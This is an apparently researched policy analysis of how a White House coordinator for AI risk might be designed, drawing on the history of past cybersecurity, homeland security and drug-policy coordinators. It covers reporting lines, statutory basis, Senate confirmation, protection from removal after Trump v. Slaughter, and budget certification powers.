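Obama finally appointed Schmidt in December 2009 as a special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three grades. The plan for two bosses had been dropped, and Schmidt reported to John Brennan, a deputy national security adviser. PolitiFact's *Coordinator named, but does not report directly to the president* noted this reporting line and rated the campaign promise a compromise. Several people had reportedly turned the job down first. SC Media says most of them thought it carried too much responsibility for too little authority.

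The seven months without a coordinator slowed agencies' work. GAO's *Cyberspace Policy* (2010) found that two of 24 recommendations had been fully implemented, the appointments of the coordinator and of a privacy official. Sixteen of the other 22 had no milestones or plans. Agency officials attributed their slow progress partly to the vacancy, because the coordinator was supposed to assign their roles and nobody had done so.

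The White House rated its own progress higher than the auditors did. It listed the updated national cyber strategy as complete, arguing that earlier strategies were still relevant and that it had updated them on particular issues, but the auditors disagreed. Still, many of the recommendations were broad and would have taken years no matter who held the post, and ten months is a short time to judge Schmidt. The audit is stronger evidence about the effects of leaving a post empty than about where in government the post should sit.

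Michael Daniel followed Schmidt and served until the end of Obama's presidency. During his tenure, the National Institute of Standards and Technology produced a voluntary framework of cybersecurity practices for companies, and Congress passed a law on sharing information about threats. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was Daniel's doing. In 2020 he testified to Congress about the post's limits. The NSC works mainly inside the government and with foreign governments, and strict rules limit its staff's dealings with companies. It also isn't set up to handle domestic economic questions or emerging technology. Daniel therefore opposed just re-creating his old job, though he thought even that would be better than having no coordinator. The same limits would probably matter more for AI, because a handful of companies build the models and know the most about them.

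### How the post ended

President Trump's first coordinator, Rob Joyce, reported to Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser. Joyce had previously run the National Security Agency's elite hacking unit. In his 14 months as coordinator, he worked on several new policies and disclosed more about how the government decides whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for its own use.

John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018. Bossert resigned the next day, and less than a week later the White House confirmed that Joyce was leaving too, according to Nextgov's *White House Cybersecurity Coordinator Leaving Office* (2018). Joyce left on May 11. Bing's *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position* reports that an aide to Bolton emailed the NSC staff the following Tuesday to say that the cybersecurity coordinator post was gone and that this would cut "another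 layer of bureaucracy".

Bolton's reasoning had some merit. The NSC already had two senior directors for cybersecurity, a coordinator above them added a layer, and the administration published a national cyber strategy that September without one. But neither director had Joyce's experience, one was only acting, and Daniel considered the change a step backward. Joyce's performance seems to have mattered little. He had a respected boss with access to the president, and the arrangement collapsed within about five weeks of that boss's departure. A member of the House said in the Congressional Record (2020) that none of the presidents had given the post the "gravitas and authority" it needed. Congress created the National Cyber Director by statute soon afterward.

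### Ridge and Klain

Tom Ridge had far more access to the president than any of the cyber coordinators did. *Organizing for Homeland Security* (Davis, 2002) points out that Ridge was already Bush's friend when Bush made him head of the new Office of Homeland Security in October 2001, and that the job came with cabinet rank, a place in the Executive Office of the President and an interagency council. According to the Wilson Center, White House spokesmen told critics that Ridge had all the authority he needed because he met Bush three or more times a day.

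A Brookings commentary made the best argument for this arrangement about six months into Ridge's tenure, when it contended that he was already proving his critics wrong. It argued that few people would want to be White House chief of staff or national security adviser if legal authority and budget were all that counted, because those jobs carry little of either. Cabinet secretaries control budgets and administer statutes, yet they know that the power is often in the West Wing.

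Another Brookings piece pointed out that without influence over budgets and hiring, Ridge's "sole power rests on the president's willingness to intervene on his behalf." A coordinator can ask the president to intervene only so often. Even three meetings a day with Bush would not let Ridge raise every dispute, and the departments knew it. Meanwhile, OMB was deciding how to divide $20 billion in emergency money and marking up the next year's budgets, whether or not anyone from Ridge's office was there.

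*The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security* describes Ridge's office as having a vast but vague mandate, too few staff, no budget leverage, and a council that rarely met. In June 2002 Bush gave in to Congress and proposed a full department. Members of Congress had been criticizing him for not giving Ridge what Representative Jane Harman called a "real job" (Government Executive, 2004). Congress had its own reasons for preferring a secretary, whom it could confirm and question. Even so, Ridge had daily access to a popular wartime president, which should have made his office the best possible case for coordination by access alone, and Bush gave up on it within nine months.

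Ron Klain's job was much smaller. Obama appointed him in October 2014 to coordinate the response to Ebola, after a patient died of it in Dallas and two nurses caught it. Klain had no medical background, but he had been chief of staff to two vice presidents and knew how the White House worked. Like Clarke in 2001, he reported to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. Having two bosses seems to have done little harm, presumably because they and the president wanted the same thing and the job was going to end soon. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding in December, and Klain left in February 2015.

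Klain succeeded where Ridge failed partly because he had a clear task, but he was also lucky with timing. Obama had ordered troops to West Africa the month before the appointment, and the United States had only a handful of Ebola cases. Ridge had to get dozens of agencies to permanently change how they worked. An AI coordinator might get a job as limited as Klain's, such as managing the release of one dangerous model, and do it well with only borrowed authority. But the broader job of coordinating AI risk looks a lot more like Ridge's.

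### Influence from a weak office

Ball had neither Ridge's rank nor his access. He was a senior policy adviser at OSTP for only a few months, and the office controls no budget and has no natural veto. Yet he wrote most of the AI Action Plan, a 2025 strategy with more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies.

Ball attributes his influence mainly to controlling the draft, which let him decide between agencies' conflicting comments. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, so he was running roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations at once instead of letting the whole government comment on everything. White House offices got the full text about a month in advance, but agencies saw it only at the last minute, and even then could object only to their own parts. He also visited agencies in person to explain what he wanted. Few people in the White House knew much about AI, so colleagues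 with an urgent question had a reason to ask him.

He was also lucky. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, reorganized the NSC staff, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP by default. Ball says this made OSTP more powerful inside the White House but perhaps weaker with the departments, because a cabinet secretary finds it harder to resist the White House when the NSC is involved too.

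Ball's account shows that an adviser can shape a document without personal access to the president. But he relied heavily on the authority of people above him. Trump had ordered the plan in his first days in office, and Ball's boss, Michael Kratsios, was an assistant to the president. The plan also placed weaker demands on agencies than an order would have. Ball describes it as a "should" document with no "shalls", and agencies fight harder over commands than suggestions.

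Ball calls implementation the hard part. He says that if an agency stalls, the White House should first try to resolve the problem with the agency, and if that fails, someone has to call the chief of staff. He left before anyone could know how many of the recommendations the agencies would carry out, and said the next stage needed people who knew the agencies better than he did. On the influence test, he clearly changed the agenda and the text, but there is little evidence on whether the agencies acted.

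### Does access matter most?

The best recent evidence that access to the president can matter more than formal office is from May 2026, when David Sacks succeeded in holding back the AI order with a phone call, though he no longer had a White House post. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that neither the Treasury Secretary, who had pushed for the order, nor the National Cyber Director knew in advance that Trump would postpone it.

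However, Sacks was trying to stop an order, which takes one conversation with the president. Carrying out an order takes months of work by people who will never meet him, and Clarke and Ridge struggled to move money or get agencies to change even though they had access. Access seems close to necessary for winning a major dispute with a cabinet secretary, unless the coordinator can rely on a boss who has it, but it is clearly not sufficient for the rest of the job.

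Access also depends on a coordinator's personal relationship with the president, so a successor doesn't inherit it. Clarke kept his staff but lost his access when Clinton left office, and Joyce's job ended soon after Bossert's. A president who likes his AI coordinator may see no need to give the office anything beyond access, and the next coordinator will then start with very little. This is a serious problem for advanced AI risk, which will last longer than any one president's relationship with a coordinator.

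### Choosing a boss

None of the cyber coordinators reported to the chief of staff. Their work moved under a cabinet secretary only once, in 2003, when the White House post disappeared. The comparison below therefore rests on few cases and partly on judgment.

| Reports to | What the coordinator gains | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| President | Departments assume that the coordinator speaks for him | He has little time to supervise anyone, and may lose interest |
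| Chief of staff | The quickest way to press a stalled agency, and influence over the president's schedule | Immediate crises crowd out slow work |
| National security adviser | The committee system and classified information | AI competes with wars for attention, and NSC rules limit contact with companies |
| Cabinet secretary | Legal powers, money and permanent staff | Other secretaries see a rival, and the coordinator inherits one department's interests |

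For an AI coordinator, the choice of boss is mainly between the chief of staff and the national security adviser. Ball puts the chief of staff's planning horizon at about ten days. That suits a dispute over a model due for release within a month, but not a two-year effort to prepare for AI-designed pathogens. The national security adviser has the committees for long projects, but because AI matters so much to the economy, an economic adviser would probably demand that the coordinator report to them too, as Summers did. Agreeing would give the coordinator two bosses, as Clarke had. One boss, with a duty to consult the economic adviser, is probably safer.

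The best reporting line also depends on the president. Ball reports that Trump prefers to control the government through cabinet secretaries he knows well, and that White House staff now leave more rules to the departments. Under such a president, a coordinator inside the right department might have better access than one in the White House. A law that fixed the reporting line would suit some presidents, but those who disliked it would bypass it.

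A seat on the National Security Council (NSC) is easier to guarantee than access to the president. Daniel suggested that Congress give a cyber director a place in the NSC and let the president decide how to arrange it, for instance by also making the director a deputy national security adviser. A similar arrangement for AI would include the coordinator in NSC meetings when Commerce and Treasury disagreed about a model, whether or not the president already knew the coordinator. Someone would still have to schedule those meetings, however, and Clarke waited seven months for one in 2001.

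## Statutory basis and Senate confirmation

John Bolton's aide could abolish the cybersecurity coordinator by email in 2018 because no law required the post. A president can close an office that Congress created by statute only if Congress passes another law.

Besides creating the position, a statute can set out the coordinator's duties, which spares a new appointee the kind of argument over the job that took Obama's officials six weeks in 2009. It can also authorize money, though Congress still has to appropriate it. The law creating the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) took effect in January 2021, but the office had no regular budget until an infrastructure law provided $21 million that November. A statute can also require departments to consult the coordinator before they act, and it can require the coordinator to report to Congress, which gives at least one committee a reason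 to follow the subject.

But a statute can't make the president listen to the coordinator. *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* (DeBacker, 2021) sets out the executive branch's view that Congress cannot constitutionally require a president to seek advice from a particular official, or forbid him to seek it from anyone else. Federal courts have suggested the same. The National Cyber Director is by law the president's principal adviser on coordinating cyber policy, but Trump postponed the AI order in May 2026 without telling the director first.

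### The Solarium Commission's proposal

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 to find a strategy for defending the country against major cyberattacks. Its fourteen members were four serving legislators, four executive branch leaders and six outside experts. In July 2020, three of them explained the commission's main proposal to a House committee in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding, 2020). They said that the White House lacked lasting leadership on cybersecurity, a consistent advocate for it and a clear strategy, and that Congress could not oversee the subject properly without a central leader.

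The commission weighed four designs. Two of them, a new cabinet department and a new agency under an existing secretary, would have had more influence, but the commissioners thought building a department would take too long and delay urgent work. They preferred to strengthen existing agencies, especially CISA. They also rejected a cyber adviser on the NSC staff, modeled on the homeland security adviser. Earlier cyber coordinators had existed only through executive policy, and some administrations had left the post empty, so another NSC adviser would have had the same weakness. The commission chose the fourth design, a new office in the Executive Office of the President under a Senate-confirmed director.

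The commissioners called Congress their "customer", and four of them were legislators, so they were likely to favor an official whom Congress could confirm and question. But they had Bolton's email as evidence, and few people in cybersecurity disputed the diagnosis. King, Gallagher and Chris Inglis told senators that the proposal was in both chambers' defense bills, and Inglis later became the first director.

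Trump vetoed the final bill for reasons unrelated to the cyber director, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. President Biden inherited the office, but before it had a director he created a separate post on the NSC staff, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies. He gave that official the lead on writing cyber strategy. If Vaughn is right that czars are weaker when Congress demanded them, the cyber director was likely to be weak from the start.

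### What section 1752 lets the director do

The National Cyber Director's powers come from section 1752 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which is now part of the U.S. Code. Most of the verbs that define those powers fall into four groups.

| Verb | What the director does | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Counsels the president on coordinating cyber policy; offers advice to the NSC and departments "for their consideration" | The president, or whoever received the advice |
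| Review | Monitors how well, and at what cost, departments carry out the national strategy; checks whether their budget proposals fit it | The department head, whom the director then advises |
| Recommend | Proposes changes to departments' organization, personnel, spending and policies; proposes how closely federal cyber centers should work together | The department head, or the president for the cyber centers |
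| Direct | Hires ONCD's own staff and prescribes their duties | The director, but only inside ONCD |

The section uses the verb "direct" elsewhere, but never authorizes the director to direct a department. The president may "direct" the director to take on other functions. A later list forbids the director to "interfere with or to direct" criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. The same list leaves every department head's authority unchanged.

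Some verbs are harder to classify as advice or command. The director has to "lead" the coordination of national strategy, but under the section this means monitoring, recommending, reviewing, coordinating and reporting. The strongest candidate for a power to command is "ensuring", which occurs seven times, always about responding to cyberattacks. For example, the director must ensure that agencies rehearse their defensive plans and that the response to a major attack follows the plans the president has approved. DeBacker considers this the only duty that comes close to being more than advice, but concludes that it still isn't a power, because the director cannot force anyone to follow the plan. If CISA and the FBI disagreed about who should enter a hospital's network first, the director could remind them what the plan said, but would need the president to enforce it.

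The section also lets the director issue rules and regulations. *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work* (Costello and Montgomery, 2021) correctly describes this power as rare among White House offices, but DeBacker points out that such rules cannot give the director any authority that the statute does not. They are useful mainly for running the office.

Congress gave the director less power than the Solarium commissioners had asked for. They wanted the director to lead the development of the national cyber strategy, but under the law the director only advises on its development and leads the coordination of its implementation. They wanted the director to certify budgets, but the law only provides for reviewing them. They also wanted the director to have a statutory seat on the NSC and the power, with the national security adviser's agreement, to call cabinet-level meetings.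 Congress instead allowed the director to participate in the NSC and let the president decide whether to include the director on the Principals Committee. Biden did so in February 2021. Trump's 2025 memorandum omitted the director from its lists, which required no change to the statute.

### Functions without powers

Costello and Montgomery asked whether the director had the powers to be effective and answered, "No, not through legislation alone." Their admission is more credible because both had worked for the Solarium Commission and were defending the office it had proposed.

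Costello and Montgomery explain that the law gives the director functions and responsibilities but few powers that the president did not already hold. Congress intended this, they say, because it usually avoids telling presidents how to use their advisers. They therefore expected the director's real powers to come from executive orders. They wanted Biden to define the director's part in security decisions, budget reviews and rulemaking, and to revise Obama's directive on cyber incidents, which had put the NSC's coordinator in charge of the interagency response group.

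The same article argues that the law will protect cybersecurity from turf battles and from changes in a president's interest, but also that the director's authority depends on the president's confidence. Both can be true only if the law protects the office's existence and not its influence. Costello and Montgomery expected Congress to add powers as it learned how presidents used the post. Four years later, Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, still put stronger authorities for ONCD first among their five priorities and listed "weak statutory authorities" among the threats to national resilience.

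Frazier proposes defining the National Cyber Director's role with wording that Congress used for the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until 1962, when Congress moved the job to a special representative in the Executive Office of the President because it thought foreign policy had too much influence on trade decisions. By the end of the 1970s, the law gave the representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating its implementation. Frazier would give the National Cyber Director primary responsibility for cyber strategy and lead responsibility for the response to emerging cyber risks.

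The Trade Representative's statutory wording would probably help a coordinator in an argument over who chairs a meeting. But the Trade Representative also negotiates agreements with foreign governments, so other departments have to deal with that office. A coordinator given the same wording but no comparable work would gain less. The nearest equivalent for AI might be negotiating testing agreements with developers, but CAISI already does that, and moving that work to the coordinator would make it more like a lead agency.

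### Which agencies survive

Survival is one indicator in the influence test, and the political scientist David Lewis has measured how much a statute contributes to it. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the official United States Government Manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. (That is 59 percent, although the article gives 62.)

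Lewis then used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate each agency's hazard rate, roughly the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. In this model, each characteristic multiplies an underlying hazard by a constant, e^β, where β is estimated from the data. For creation by statute, β was −0.73, so agencies that Congress created had about half the yearly risk (e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48) of agencies that the executive created on its own. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Together, these estimates imply that a statutory agency after a change of party faced about 0.8 times the risk of an executive-created agency without one, so a statute slightly more than offset the change.

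Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data to model how long agencies last. Agencies with a statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than those without one, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty. These differences held up when Lewis controlled for the agency's size, its type of work, whether it was meant to be temporary, and whether different parties held Congress and the White House when it began.

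Lewis's estimates probably still overstate the effect of a statute by itself. Congress is more likely to legislate for an agency that has strong supporters, and those supporters will defend it later. Lewis wanted to control for this support but had no measure of it. The data also exclude purely advisory bodies, which are the most similar to a White House coordinator. And Lewis measured whether an organization's structure lasted, so an office that kept its name but lost its staff would count as surviving.

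Lewis argues that agencies last longer when they are insulated from the president, because their policies then stay closer to what Congress wants. The insulating features include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, seats reserved for both parties, and permission to bypass OMB's budget review. These features would make a coordinator ineffective, because departments defer to a coordinator mainly when they think the president backs the request.

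### Offices that presidents left empty or went around

In 2007, in a law carrying out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, Congress created a coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists. The law put the post in the Executive Office of the President, required Senate confirmation, and assigned duties that included preparing a strategy and a coordinated budget. No president has filled the post as Congress wrote it. President Bush never nominated anyone, and President Obama gave a similar job to Gary Samore but placed him on the NSC staff, where he did not need confirmation.

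DeBacker's legal analysis describes the executive branch's view that Congress had not obliged the president to nominate a National Cyber Director when the post was vacant, so he could leave it empty. Presidents have treated the weapons post the same way. Obama had made nuclear security a priority, and Samore's appointment suggests that he wanted the work done by someone inside his own NSC. The law may have helped to put the job on his agenda, but it did not determine who held it or to whom that person answered.

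Bolton broke up the NSC's pandemic team in May 2018. After COVID-19, Congress responded much as it had for cybersecurity, creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022. Biden opened it in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general, but in 2025 the Trump administration left it nearly unstaffed. The statute prevented a president from abolishing the office on his own but couldn't make him hire anyone. The office would probably still count as surviving in Lewis's data.

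The act that established the National Cyber Director also created the National AI Initiative Office inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office opened in January 2021, and Congress gave it the job of supporting research coordination among agencies and acting as a point of contact on federal AI work. That was a sensible job in 2020, when few people in government were thinking about models that could break into a hospital's network. In October 2023, Biden created a new White House AI Council under a deputy chief of staff to coordinate AI policy across the departments, a job Congress had never given the Initiative Office. A statute written for AI risk today could go out of date just as fast, so it would be better to define the coordinator's task broadly than to list the dangers of 2026.

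These cases show that a law is not enough, though it can still help. They come to mind because they went badly, and a fair count would include the drug control office, which Congress created in 1988 and which has outlasted several presidents with little interest in it. Even an empty office has some value, since the next president can fill it without new legislation, and Friedrichs's successor will start with a legal mandate.

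### What Senate confirmation adds

The Solarium commissioners expected Senate confirmation to give the director bipartisan support, signal that Congress cared about the subject, make oversight easier and help the post outlast changes of president. Confirmation also makes an official eligible to exercise powers that Congress has given the president, a legal effect that gets less attention. A federal statute, 3 U.S.C. § 301, lets a president delegate those powers, but only to heads of departments and agencies or other Senate-confirmed officials, so an ordinary White House adviser doesn't qualify.

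DeBacker lists powers that a president could therefore delegate to the National Cyber Director. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for instance, the director could require companies to report foreign cyberattacks. The president could also let the director finish incident plans without presidential approval, or delegate some powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill defense orders first. A confirmed AI coordinator could receive similar powers, which would go well beyond giving advice. But the president would have to choose to delegate them and could take them back at any time.

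Confirmation does less for accountability than its supporters hope. Costello and Montgomery expected the director to testify before Congress routinely, and directors have testified. But DeBacker argues that confirmation gives Congress no additional legal power to compel testimony. DeBacker expects the White House to treat questions to the director much like questions to any other presidential adviser, first referring committees to the departments for the information and usually offering a briefing or a written answer in place of internal emails. Costello and Montgomery also think the Freedom of Information Act broadly covers the office, subject to large exemptions, while DeBacker thinks it does not apply because the office has no substantial authority independent of the president. An AI coordinator's statute should therefore expressly require reports and testimony, although a White House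 might resist the testimony.

Confirmation hearings produce a public record against which a director's later conduct can be compared. Sean Cairncross, the third National Cyber Director, told the Senate that he had no technical background in cyber, and promised in writing to look for barriers to sharing information between government and companies. Frazier later found that promise hard to reconcile with reports that Cairncross was reluctant about the 2026 AI order. The Senate confirmed Cairncross by a wide margin, but this gave him no evident advantage over the Treasury Secretary, who pushed the order forward.

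The main drawback of requiring Senate confirmation is delay. Between January 2021 and August 2025, ONCD had no confirmed director for about 23 of 55 months. Inglis took office about six months after the law passed and left in February 2023. The Washington Post (2023) reported that July that Biden had passed over the acting director for the permanent job. The Senate did not confirm Harry Coker until December. Coker left with Biden in January 2025, and Cairncross did not start until August.

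The Senate caused only part of this delay. It took about two months to confirm Inglis, more than four to confirm Coker and nearly six to confirm Cairncross. Presidents spent most of the remaining time choosing a nominee. Obama took seven months to fill his cyber post in 2009, although it did not require Senate confirmation. Still, six months is a long time when the government may have 30 days to examine a new model. A statute can limit the damage by naming a deputy who automatically becomes acting coordinator, but an acting coordinator will find it harder to win an argument with a cabinet secretary who expects to outlast them.

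A president may also trust a confirmed coordinator less. Andrew Grotto, a critic of the design, argued that congressional committees consider it their right to question confirmed officials, which could make a president more guarded with them. Costello and Montgomery reply that presidents don't distance themselves from the secretary of defense just because Congress can call the secretary to testify. That comparison isn't very reassuring for a coordinator, because a president has to work with the defense secretary, who runs the Pentagon, but can get advice on AI from anyone. Biden's decision to put a second cyber official on the NSC staff is consistent with Grotto's concern, though he may simply have wanted someone in place at once.

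Senate confirmation is probably worth the delay if the coordinator will hold delegated powers or have real influence over whether a company may release a model. The delay is harder to justify for a coordinator who only convenes meetings and writes recommendations.

### Can Congress protect a coordinator from dismissal?

Since June 2026, Congress has had much less scope to protect officials from dismissal. This limits its ability to give an AI coordinator a protected fixed term, which might make it easier for the coordinator to give unwelcome advice. The National Cyber Director has no such protection and, under section 1752, serves "at the pleasure of the President".

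The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any cause the statute required, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. It held that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise executive power, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will. The Court had foreshadowed this ruling in 2025, when it blocked an order reinstating Gwynne Wilcox to the National Labor Relations Board because the board probably exercised considerable executive power.

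The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes which removal protections remain. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Reserve's distinct history. The Court left open whether certain specialized courts and lower-ranking officers appointed by department heads can have such protection. It also declined to define executive power fully, though it said that an agency exercises it when carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties.

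An AI coordinator who could order a developer to delay a model would clearly fit that description, so the president could almost certainly fire the coordinator at will. A coordinator who only gave advice would arguably exercise no executive power, and Congress could try to protect that person from removal, though the Court wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" the president "with those with whom he cannot work". The protection would be worth little anyway, because a president could stop inviting an unwanted adviser to meetings.

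Congress could also impose procedural duties on the departments. Section 1752 puts nearly all its duties on the director, but an AI statute could require the Commerce Secretary to notify the coordinator before restricting access to a model, and to answer any objection in writing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use the powers Congress gives them, but a rule aimed at one kind of decision might face a legal challenge. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies. The secretary could still restrict access despite an objection, and the president could still fire the coordinator for objecting.

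## Budget authority

Tom Ridge complained that it was hard to coordinate without a checkbook, but coordinators almost never get to spend other departments' money. Congress has instead given a few of them a role in the process departments use to request funding. How much influence this gives them depends largely on how early they get involved and whether OMB agrees.

### The budget calendar

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, and departments start preparing for it about a year and a half earlier. Bureaus send their requests to the department head in early summer, and departments send theirs to OMB in the fall. Around Thanksgiving, OMB replies with preliminary decisions, which officials call the passback. Departments can appeal to OMB and then to the president, who sends a budget to Congress in February. Congress often changes the president's figures.

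GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) follows one coordinator, the drug czar's Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), through a full budget cycle. The dates below are from ONDCP's work on the fiscal 1999 budget, and the order of events is much the same today.

| When | What happens | Where a coordinator can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 1997 | Agencies draft their first requests | Publish a strategy and issue funding guidance |
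| June to August | Agencies send requests to their department heads | Review the drafts and tell secretaries what is missing |
| September and October | Departments submit requests to OMB | Check whether the departments made the changes |
| November | OMB sends the passback | Certify each request, or refuse to |
| December | Departments appeal and the president decides | Appeal to OMB or the president for more money |
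| February to October 1998 | Congress debates and appropriates | Testify and write to the appropriations committees |
| From October 1998 | Departments spend | Approve or block moves of money between programs |

An AI coordinator who started in December 2026 would be in time to appeal OMB's decisions on the fiscal 2028 budget, but too late to influence what the departments requested. The first budget the coordinator could work on from the beginning would be fiscal 2029's, and agencies would get that money in October 2028 at the earliest. By contrast, only about two months passed in 2026 between the release of Mythos and Commerce's order cutting off foreign users. Budget power is therefore suited to building laboratories and test ranges, but is of little use in an emergency unless the coordinator can also move money during the year.

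### Five budget powers, from weak to strong

The power to comment is the weakest form of budget authority. The coordinator reads a department's budget request and says whether it fits the national strategy, but the department head can ignore the answer.

Joint guidance is a memo that the coordinator signs with the director of OMB, telling departments what to prioritize in next year's budget requests. Departments take the memo more seriously with the OMB director's signature because OMB will soon decide how much money they get. But the coordinator first has to persuade OMB, whose usual job is to hold spending down.

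Certification is a formal finding on whether a department's budget request is adequate for the strategy. A refusal to certify embarrasses the department, particularly if Congress gets a copy, but it doesn't provide any money.

A veto on moving funds requires a department to get the coordinator's approval before it shifts money Congress has appropriated from one program to another. The veto is binding, but it can only keep money where it is.

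The form of budget authority closest to Ridge's checkbook is control of an appropriation, in which Congress gives the money to the coordinator, who decides which agencies receive it.

The order is approximate, because a memo backed by an enthusiastic OMB director probably moves more money than a certificate from a coordinator whom the president ignores. ONDCP has had all five powers in some form, so it is the best available test.

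### How the drug office certifies a budget

The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the current procedure. By July 1, the director of ONDCP sends departments recommendations for the next budget and the four years after it. Each agency sends its drug budget request to the director and its own superiors at the same time, before OMB sees it. If the director finds the request inadequate, ONDCP replies with a written description of the funding levels and programs that would make it adequate.

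The agency head then has to include those levels in the submission to OMB and state how the changes affect the agency's other work. In the fall, the director checks the submission and either certifies to Congress that the funding is sufficient or decertifies it as insufficient.

The agency head "shall include" the director's figures, which on paper is close to a power of command, but this duty binds only the agency. OMB can remove the money a few weeks later, and the director then has to appeal like everyone else.

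Judging whether a budget is adequate is also less technical than it sounds. In the fiscal 1999 cycle, analysts asked whether a request matched the strategy, whether it covered the programs in ONDCP's guidance, and whether the amounts looked sufficient. Internal memos described the result as a collective opinion. The law that created ONDCP called for separate reviews of programs, agencies and whole departments. GAO's *Drug Control*, an earlier audit, found this impractical in 1993, so ONDCP worked mainly with whole departments. It issued 14 decisions covering about 93 percent of the money, and three of the recipients passed without submitting a complete drug budget.

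### The Pentagon dispute of 1997

The drug czar in 1997 was Barry McCaffrey, a retired Army general who sat in the president's cabinet. Drug czars stopped sitting in the cabinet in 2009, according to *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021).

In September the Pentagon sent ONDCP a preliminary counterdrug budget of $809 million for fiscal 1999. McCaffrey asked for $141 million more: $75 million to reduce coca production in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard's antidrug work, $24 million for Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean.

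William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, called the request excessive. He objected partly on practical grounds, saying that the Pentagon would have trouble spending more than the $12 million it already planned for Mexico and that it needed new authority from Congress for the Andean work. On November 6 McCaffrey notified Cohen that he could not certify the budget, and the next day he sent similar letters to officials in the administration and Congress.

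The dispute quickly became public. McCaffrey told the Washington Post that the Pentagon "just blew it off" (Government Executive, *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat*, 1997). The White House spokesman replied that OMB would settle the matter quietly and "not in The Washington Post". An unnamed ONDCP official said in the Los Angeles Times that the office was doing this "to make a point" (*Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*).

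McCaffrey appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December the Pentagon announced it would support more counterdrug money, and late that month it settled with OMB on $883 million. That was $74 million above the draft, just over half the increase McCaffrey wanted. The Pentagon also agreed to shift $15 million in expected savings to the National Guard program. Congress later raised the total to $937 million, close to McCaffrey's original target of $950 million.

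McCaffrey probably deserves only part of the credit for this. The Pentagon had told ONDCP in September that it might add counterdrug money once it finished its overall budget, so part of the $74 million could have come anyway. Congress had its own reasons for spending more on stopping drug shipments, and McCaffrey opposed the drug interdiction act that it passed in the same package. Still, the Pentagon changed its position about five weeks after he refused to certify, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a coordinator changing a department's budget.

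### What the auditors found

GAO followed three other agencies through the same cycle, and certification had less effect on them. Between summer and fall, the Drug Enforcement Administration lowered its request by $82 million and the Customs Service lowered its by $71 million. ONDCP certified both requests because it still considered the amounts sufficient.

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) wanted at least $400 million more for drug treatment at the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, part of Health and Human Services (HHS), and drafted a letter refusing to certify the agency's budget. HHS then added about $192 million to the request it had already sent to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which the agency's officials called an unusual concession. ONDCP certified the budget about a week later. OMB kept the added treatment money but cut other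 parts of the agency's budget, and the president asked Congress for about $1.36 billion in total. That was less than HHS had requested before ONDCP's threat, so the threat shifted the request toward treatment without increasing the total.

Overall, the certification process raised the proposed budget of only one of the four agencies that GAO studied, the Pentagon, whose budget ONDCP had refused to certify.

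ONDCP also got money without a public fight. In December 1997, it asked OMB for another $719 million for five programs. The president approved $100 million and let ONDCP recommend how to divide it, and ONDCP gave $25 million to Customs for inspection equipment. With this arrangement, ONDCP came close to controlling an appropriation.

As of 2011, ONDCP had decertified only one budget, the Pentagon's. ONDCP officials argued in GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) that the power gave them valuable leverage even when they didn't use it. The HHS case supports their claim. But a coordinator might also use a power only once in more than twenty years because using it has too many drawbacks.

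ONDCP used its stronger powers even less. When GAO asked in 1999, its officials could not recall ever blocking an agency's request to move funds. They had never transferred money from one agency to another, which requires the consent of both agency heads, and thought that doing so could damage working relationships. They had also never issued a fund control notice, an order that specifies when an agency may spend its drug money and on what.

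Four of the six agencies that GAO questioned for the 2011 report said the timing of ONDCP's funding guidance caused them difficulty. In three of the previous five budget years, two of them had to submit their first drafts before the guidance existed. Five of the six also said that ONDCP was not the only body setting their priorities, usually because OMB or their own department made the decisions.

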